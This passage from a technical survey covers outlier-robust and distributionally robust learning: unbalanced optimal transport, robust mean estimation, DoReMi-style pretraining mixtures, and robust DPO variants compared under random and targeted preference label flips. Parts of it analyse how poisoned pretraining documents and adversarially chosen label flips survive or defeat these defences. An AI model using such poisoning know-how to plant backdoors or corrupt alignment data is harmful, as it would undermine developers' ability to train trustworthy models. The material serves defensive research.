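### A price for discarding data

A fixed share $\varepsilon$ is a hard limit, and a developer may prefer a soft one. *On making optimal transport robust to all outliers* (2022) explains that unbalanced optimal transport relaxes the rule that a plan must conserve mass, so a plan may drop some of the data for a penalty instead of moving it. If the penalty in the line example were 10 per unit of mass, dropping the planted tenth would add 1 to the total, while moving it would add 14.1. Dropping a point adds less than moving it whenever the distance is more than 10, and the developer doesn't have to say in advance how many such points there are.

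Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, build an ambiguity set from an unbalanced optimal transport distance. They prove that, for smooth losses, the worst case has an equivalent dual problem, and they give a version that replaces the constraint with a penalty and takes less computation. According to Li and colleagues, the formulation also subtracts a penalty, based on prior knowledge, that further reduces the weight of contaminated data.

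In Wang and colleagues' experiments on contaminated training data, their method was more robust than both ordinary Wasserstein DRO and Nietert and colleagues' method, but they proved no bound on the estimation error. Their penalty for dropping data replaces $\varepsilon$, so the user still has to decide how far away a point must be to count as an outlier.

### Two checks and the earlier methods

Li and colleagues argue that the method of Nietert and colleagues fails one of their two checks, since it does not reduce to outlier-robust learning when there is no shift. If $\rho=0$ and $\mathcal{G}$ imposes no limit, the ambiguity set is the full total variation ball, whose worst case combines CVaR with the largest possible loss. The computable version becomes CVaR at level $1-\varepsilon$ as $\sigma$ goes to infinity. In both cases, training concentrates on the high losses that an outlier-robust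 method should discount, as in the first row of the table above.

Both limits depend on removing the moment bound. Li and colleagues call that bound a computational aid that is not part of the original definition. But Nietert and colleagues include $\mathcal{G}$ in their definition and describe such assumptions as necessary for meaningful guarantees. With a finite bound and $\rho=0$, the objective is the restricted worst case of Zhu and colleagues, which resists outliers. The criticism applies to a developer who has no idea how widely clean data spread.

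The other check is whether the method reduces to ordinary Wasserstein DRO when there are no outliers. Because of the moment bound, it does so only if $\sigma$ is infinite, and for any finite $\sigma$ it protects against fewer distributions. This seems a minor fault as long as the bound admits every shift that the developer expects.

Li and colleagues also object that the error grows with the dimension, and that the worst-case squared error for estimating a mean is infinite when $p<2$. For linear models, the result for $k$ features largely answers the point about dimension. The infinite worst case again assumes no moment bound. But squared error is a problem for the guarantees of Nietert and colleagues, because it requires $p=2$, and their bound for data with bounded variance then contains a term of order $\sqrt d$ that doesn't shrink as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

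DORO's objective has the right form in both limits, but Li and colleagues criticize its algorithm and its guarantee. Their counterexample is mean estimation. Clean points come from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, and the outliers all lie along one axis at distance $\sqrt d$ from the center. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$, the outliers are 100 units from the center. In so many dimensions, nearly all clean points are also about 100 units from the center, each in its own direction.

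Even if DORO starts at the true mean, it drops no outliers at first, because their squared distance from the mean is 10,000, the same as the average for clean points. The 5% of points with the highest losses are therefore clean. After DORO drops them, outliers make up 5.3% of the remaining points and pull the estimate 5.3 units toward them. The outliers then have lower losses than almost all clean points, so DORO never drops them.

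Li and colleagues treat this as a failure of the step-by-step algorithm, but the exact minimum of the objective lies in the same place. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues still holds. Its bound includes the root-mean-square loss, which is about 10,000 here, so the bound allows an excess loss of several thousand, and the actual excess is 28.

The other complaint is about the form of that guarantee. Zhai and colleagues assume that the loss has bounded moments, whereas the usual assumption in robust statistics is that the data do. For squared error, bounding the loss's second moment amounts to bounding the data's fourth moment. Under this assumption, DORO's theorem gives an error of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ in the estimated mean, while known estimators achieve $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, these are 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

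### Replacing each average with a robust mean

The outliers in the counterexample are invisible to a method that looks only at distances from the center, but they all lie in one direction. Along that axis the data have a variance of about 476, compared with about 1 along any other. Modern robust mean estimation relies on this. The version that Li and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Give every point the same weight, and compute the weighted mean and covariance.
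2. Find the direction in which the points vary most.
3. Score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Among the points with the highest scores, which together hold a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight, cut each weight in proportion to the score. The top point loses all its weight.
5. Repeat until the points have lost a share $2\varepsilon$ of the weight in total, and return the last mean.

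If the clean data have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the error of this mean is of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, whatever the dimension.

Li and colleagues put this estimator inside the training of a linear model. They assume the strong contamination model for the training data and a Wasserstein-1 shift afterward, so the task is to minimize ERM plus the norm penalty on clean data that they can't see directly. To do so, they separate the loss from the data. A convex loss is the maximum of its tangent lines, so for each example

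$$\ell_i(w\cdot x_i)=\max_{\alpha_i}\big\{\alpha_i\,(w\cdot x_i)-\ell_i^*(\alpha_i)\big\},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the slope of a tangent and $\ell_i^*$, the convex conjugate, fixes the height of the line. Once the slopes are given, the inputs affect the choice of $w$ only through one average, $\frac1n\sum_i\alpha_i x_i$. For the current model's slopes, this is the ordinary gradient of the average loss.

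The algorithm is primal-dual, which means that it alternates between the model and the slopes. Each round has four steps:

1. Extrapolate every example's slope from its last two values.
2. Multiply each input by its extrapolated slope, and compute a robust mean of the products.
3. Move the model against this mean, allowing for the norm penalty and staying close to the previous model.
4. Update each example's slope for the new model, using the raw data.

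The output is a weighted average of the models from all rounds.

In the line example at $w=0$, the product is −1 for each of the nine clean points and 100 for the planted one. The plain average is 9.1, so ERM lowers $w$. The robust mean is −1, so this algorithm raises $w$ toward the correct value of 1.

Using raw data in the last step is safe. A planted example can corrupt only its own slope, so the number of bad products is the same in every round. The slopes also stay between $-3\zeta$ and $3\zeta$, even after extrapolation, and Li and colleagues prove that well-behaved inputs stay well behaved when multiplied by any slopes within these limits. The robust mean therefore stays accurate in every round, although the slopes depend on everything that happened earlier.

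With about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, the objective ends up within a constant times

$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\|w^*\|\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

of its best value, where $w^*$ is the best model. For 100 features and $\varepsilon=1\%$, that means some 10,000 examples before constants and logarithms. Cutting the contamination to a quarter halves the error. The number of rounds grows only as $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. This was the first efficient algorithm with such a guarantee for a Wasserstein shift combined with contaminated training data.

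Li and colleagues assume a linear model and a convex, Lipschitz loss, which leaves out neural networks. They report no experiments on deep networks and list nonconvex losses and other ambiguity sets as future work. The developer also has to supply $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$. A third input, the distance from the starting point to the best model, is less of a problem, since one can try successively smaller guesses and keep the best result.

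The guarantee offers little for rare groups because it bounds the average loss, and the whole error could fall on one group. In units where $\sigma\zeta\|w^*\|=1$, an error of 0.1 in the average could mean an error of about 8 for a group with a 1.2% share. The filter may even cause such an error, because a small group whose inputs all lie far out in one direction looks just like the outliers in the counterexample. A mislabeled example with an ordinary input passes the filter, since its product has an ordinary size. The guarantee still holds, because the example's effect on the average is already within the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term.

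### Groups, Wasserstein balls and a single neuron

Wasserstein distances can also be used within group DRO. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) allows the group proportions to change and each group's distribution to shift by a small Wasserstein distance. For each training image, the algorithm shifts the network's internal features in the direction that raises the loss, then applies the usual group DRO update. The permitted distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, so on Waterbirds it is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the largest group.

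This approach works with deep networks, where the norm formula doesn't apply, but it has no defense against outliers. If an attacker labels a landbird as a waterbird on land, that example would also get the large radius and the high group weight.

Cao does address bad labels and group shifts together, for the single neuron mentioned earlier. This neuron, one step beyond a linear model, outputs $s(w\cdot x)$, where $s$ is a known function such as the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Training minimizes the squared error under the worst weighting of $K$ known groups, with an optional penalty for group weights far from equal.

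The problem is hard even for this small model, because squared error is no longer convex in $w$. Without assumptions on the inputs, coming within a constant factor of the lowest error is NP-hard. Even with normally distributed inputs and a single group, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest error. A constant-factor guarantee is thus about the best one can hope for. Cao obtains one by assuming that the inputs in every group have light tails and that, for any $w$, they vary enough in all directions in the region where the neuron is active.

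Let $w^*$ be the best neuron for the worst-case weighting, and $\mathrm{OPT}$ its error on its worst group. The algorithm's output $\hat w$ satisfies

$$\|\hat w-w^*\|^2\le C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+s_0$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on neither the dimension nor the number of groups. The number of examples per group grows as $d/s_0^2$, where $s_0$ is the additional error that the developer accepts. That matches the best known rate for convex group DRO, up to logarithmic factors.

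Like the algorithm of Li and colleagues, this one alternates between updating the model and updating a set of weights, but it has only $K$ weights, one for each group. It extrapolates the weights instead of the model's parameters, so it doesn't have to store extra copies of the model. Previous work on a single neuron under both problems reweighted individual examples and needed stricter limits on the loss.

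The adversary here is weaker than in the strong contamination model because it controls the labels but not the inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover backdoor attacks, which change the inputs by adding a trigger. Bad labels in one group also weaken the guarantee for all the others. If 5% of one group's labels are wrong by 2 and every other label fits the true neuron exactly, that neuron's mean squared error on the group is $0.05\times4=0.2$. $\mathrm{OPT}$ can then be as high as 0.2, in which case the bound only guarantees that $\hat w$, which is used for every group, is within a squared distance of $0.2C$ from $w^*$.

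## Worst-case objectives in language model training

Cao writes that the neuron algorithm's group weights could be used in language model pretraining, where developers already use group DRO. Li and colleagues list pretraining, fine-tuning, pruning and alignment among the applications of DRO to language models. Pretraining and alignment are the most exposed to bad data because both can use data from many contributors.

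### Group DRO and the pretraining mixture

Developers pretrain a language model on text from several sources, such as web pages, code and medical papers, and they have to decide how much of each to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, leave this decision to group DRO. Each source is a group, and they keep the group weights from the DRO run but throw away the model:

1. Train a small reference model on an ordinary mixture. Theirs had 280 million parameters.
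2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO. Each update raises the weight of the sources on which the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's loss.
3. Average the weights over the run, and train the large model on data mixed in those proportions.

With $\alpha_i$ for the weight of source $i$ and $D_i$ for its text, the second step solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(\ell_\theta(D_i)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(D_i)\big).$$

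In a test on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, the method raised the weight of general web pages from 11.2% to 60.6% and lowered that of PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, from 10.7% to 0.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher on a set of question-answering and similar tasks, and it had a lower loss on every source, including those whose weight fell. The two small models added about 8% to the computation.

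Subtracting the reference loss is necessary because some text stays harder to predict than other text no matter how long the model trains. Uniformly random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an average loss of at least $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$, so group DRO on the raw loss would put almost all its weight on them. An invented example with four sources compares weighting by raw loss with weighting by excess loss. The weights start equal, and each of five updates multiplies them by $e^{\text{loss}}$ or $e^{\text{excess}}$, with the losses held fixed.

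| Source | Proxy loss | Reference loss | Weight, raw loss | Weight, excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 24% |
| Random tokens | 10.8 | 10.8 | 100% | 5% |
| Repetitive server logs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 5% |
| Fluent text with planted false claims | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 65% |

Comparing the proxy's loss with the reference model's loss discounts noise that no model can learn, but not false text that follows a pattern. The reference model also trained on that source and learned the pattern, so the proxy's loss stays well above the reference loss until the proxy learns it too. The gap between the two, called the excess loss, measures how much the proxy has left to learn from a source, whether or not the content is true.

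A developer who distrusts a source could leave it out of the reference model's training data. The reference loss on that source would then be high, so its excess loss would be near zero or negative, and the objective would give the source less weight. The same would happen to a legitimate source that the reference mixture barely covers, such as text in a rare language.

A source's weight also changes how many poisoned documents reach the large model, and the backdoor of Souly and colleagues needed between 100 and 250. If an ordinary mixture drew 60 poisoned documents from the web pages or 250 from PubMed Central, the new weights would draw about 324 or 11 instead. Such small numbers of documents hardly change a source's average loss, so an attacker can't use them to steer the weights and can only hope that the poisoned source gets a higher weight.

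The weights are also unstable. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy model with a billion parameters, a different collection of web text gained the most weight. *DoReMi*'s successor, *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), reports that noisy loss signals can make the weights swing widely during a run, and that finding a stable mixture may take a large fraction of the pretraining data.

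*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) applies group DRO without a reference model to a set of target tasks, such as six reasoning benchmarks. It gives the most weight to the task whose loss has fallen least in relative terms. A data source gains weight if its gradient aligns with those of the most heavily weighted tasks. This requires about 15% more gradient computations than ordinary training.

*GRAPE* should reduce the weight of a source full of noise or falsehoods, because training on it doesn't help with the benchmarks. The benchmarks act as a small trusted set, like the verified images in POTER. A backdoor hidden in otherwise useful text would keep its weight, since the surrounding text does help. A corrupted benchmark would be worse than a corrupted source, because its loss would never improve and it would keep the highest priority.

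### Preference pairs and flipped labels

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$, where an annotator preferred $y^+$. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the probability that the model gives to an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability before fine-tuning. For a scaling factor $\beta$, the margin of a pair is

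$$m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

and its loss is $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$. This is cross-entropy with two classes, and $1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the probability that the model in effect gives to the recorded preference. Before fine-tuning every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.69.

Swapping the two answers turns $m$ into $-m$, so a pair from someone with an uncommon preference can look exactly like a flipped pair from someone with a common one. In Waterbirds, one could distinguish a mislabeled image from a rare but correctly labeled one by looking at the bird.

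### Which way the weights run

Several versions of DPO are called distributionally robust, but they do not all weight pairs in the same direction. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes two. KLDPO uses a Kullback-Leibler ball and weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, as in the tilted risk with a positive tilt of $1/\tau$. At $\tau=0.05$, one of the paper's settings, a pair with a loss of 0.8 has 55 times the weight of a pair with a loss of 0.6. WDPO uses a Wasserstein ball and weights pairs equally, but adds a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the data.

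Xu and colleagues tested KLDPO and WDPO on preferences that change between training and use. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 mostly on preferences for text that expresses fear, then evaluated it on preferences that shifted step by step toward anger. DPO got much worse, while the other two methods stayed stable. In another experiment, KLDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on an instruction-following test from 62% to 75%, but its score on a multistep reasoning test fell from 44% to 36%.

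Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also derive their objective, Dr. DPO, from a Kullback-Leibler ball. It is

$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),$$

with a temperature $\beta'$ that is 1 by default. The weights are proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, so high-loss pairs count for less. This is the tilted risk with a negative tilt, which suppresses mislabeled and minority examples alike.

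The direction changes because Wu and colleagues maximize the expected log-likelihood, which is minus the loss, over distributions, so the maximum selects the distribution on which the model does best. In their toy example, one correct pair has a loss of 0.1 and one flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta'=0.1$, almost all the weight goes to the correct pair, and Wu and colleagues call this a worst-case distribution. The average loss is 0.55, Dr. DPO's value is 0.17, and a true worst case at the same temperature would be 0.93. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) make the same point in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* and call the objective a soft minimum.

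Wu and colleagues state a theorem that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under a distribution in the ball. This holds for the favorable distribution that the objective selects, but it can't hold for every distribution in the ball, because the ball contains the training data, whose average loss of 0.55 is higher than the Dr. DPO loss. Dr. DPO is the min-min form from robust statistics, which suits the wrong labels they wanted to address but not a later distribution shift.

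### Correcting flips and preparing for them

Two other methods change the loss of each pair instead of its weight. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share $\varepsilon$ of the preferences were flipped at random before training. Their method, rDPO, uses a loss whose average over such flips equals the clean loss. Since $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$, it simplifies to

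$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m .$$

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) allows up to a share $\rho$ of preferences to flip between training and use. The worst-case loss for a preference pair is then $\ell(m)+\rho\max(m,0)$.

For a positive margin $m$ and 10% flips, rDPO subtracts $0.125m$ from the DPO loss to correct for labels that have already been flipped, which makes the model more confident. *TPO* adds $0.1m$ to prepare for future flips, which makes the model less confident. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also applies the worst case to the preference label alone, on the grounds that human judgments stay inconsistent however much data one collects.

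Suppose ten people judge the same two answers, and six prefer the first. For each of these objectives, the table lists the probability that a fully trained model would in effect assign to the first answer being preferred.

| Objective | Probability |
|---|---|
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 50.5% |
| *TPO*'s label penalty, $\rho=0.1$ | 54% |
| DPO | 60% |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 62.5% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 100% |

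DPO reproduces the vote, giving $p=0.6$. Dr. DPO at its default setting maximizes the average probability of the recorded preferences, $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=1$. If the four dissenting votes are errors, this is the best result in the table. If they come from people who want the second answer, their votes have no effect on the result. If an attacker flipped enough votes to produce the majority of six, Dr. DPO trains the model to prefer the wrong answer with probability 1.

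KLDPO hardly moves from the 50% at which training starts, so the model learns almost nothing from the vote. This fits the objection in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) that worst-case versions of DPO can be overly conservative.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Wu and colleagues flipped random pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They measured how often the model ranked the two answers in a held-out pair as the annotator had:

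| Pairs flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO ranked held-out preference pairs most accurately at every noise level. Ranking accuracy does not penalize overconfidence, so it suits an objective that exaggerates majority preferences. Dr. DPO did better even when no labels were flipped, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors already in the dataset. The same gain could come from giving less weight to high-loss pairs that express sincere minority preferences, because the held-out pairs also mostly reflect the majority.

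They also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the answers annotators had chosen. The model trained with Dr. DPO won 56.7% of these comparisons with the original labels and 61.7% with 40% of the labels flipped. More noise shouldn't improve a model, so small differences on this measure mean little.

An attacker would choose which pairs to flip. Jian and Yang flipped the pairs where a reward model scored one answer furthest above the other. Dr. DPO did well when few pairs were flipped, and *TPO* did best when many were. A likely reason is that a few flips of clear cases have a high loss and lose their weight under Dr. DPO, while many flips teach the model a false pattern that it then fits well. *TPO* ran with only its label penalty here, so the experiment did not test worst-case weights on groups.

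Yang and colleagues tested a stronger attack, flipping 30% of 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit. Their model was linear in the features of a pretrained sentence encoder, so flipping a pair changes the gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the current parameters. An attacker can therefore look for flips whose vectors add up to the change that makes a chosen target model a solution of the training problem. The table gives each trained model's distance, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, from the model that DPO produces on clean data. Lower is better.

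| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips where the answers differ most | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty for leaving the starting point | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
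| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |

The two methods designed for label noise, Dr. DPO and rDPO, did far worse than plain DPO against the targeted attack. Dr. DPO's result fits the vote example. Once the flipped pairs shape the model, they have low losses and the clean pairs that contradict them have high losses, so the soft minimum suppresses the clean pairs. In rDPO, the extra push toward confidence cancels out on average only if the flips are random. Dr. DPO's result without added flips fits less well, because it ended almost exactly where DPO did even though real preference data also contain disagreement.

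KLDPO and WDPO end about 0.1 from the clean model even when no labels are flipped, so their apparent robustness to every attack probably comes from learning little from the labels, good or bad. Results for the penalized methods suggest the same explanation. The attacker's target was 40.3 units of parameter distance from the clean solution, and training started halfway between them, 20.2 units from each. Under the attack, DPO ended 30.7 units from the clean solution and a penalized version of Trim-K ended 21.2 units from it, no closer than before training.

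Trim-K, Yang and colleagues' method, removes the $K$ pairs whose two answers differ most in their features, regardless of loss, because flipping those pairs could do the most damage. It is nearly perfect in the third column because the attacker there flips exactly the pairs it removes. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them, along with many clean pairs. A budget of 30% makes this a severe test, and a linear model on fixed features is much simpler than a fine-tuned language model.

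### Worst-case weights on groups of annotators

Group DRO carries over to preferences as well. Group robust preference optimization (GRPO) computes a separate DPO loss for each group, such as annotators from different regions, and trains on the worst weighting of the groups. It is a special case of *TPO*, and Jian and Yang compared it with the alternatives on preferences about the emotions in text. They formed six groups by clustering and changed the groups' shares at test time. The worst-group accuracies were:

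| Model | DPO | GRPO | Dr. DPO | WDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 76.2% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 83.4% | 83.4% | 79.9% | 80.9% |

GRPO made almost no difference, and the effect of Dr. DPO changed sign between the two models. These small gaps don't show that down-weighting high-loss pairs harms rare groups in practice, or that group weights help them.

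Flipped labels would distort GRPO's weights as they distorted group DRO's in *Focus on the Common Good*. If 30% of one group's preferences were flipped at random, that group's average loss could not fall below 0.61, so the group would keep most of the weight. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong preference labels among the limitations of worst-case DPO.

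Subtracting the loss of a reference model, as *DoReMi* does, would remove that loss floor of 0.61. It would also remove the floor for a group whose members sincerely disagree 70 to 30, so the objective would again treat the two groups the same.
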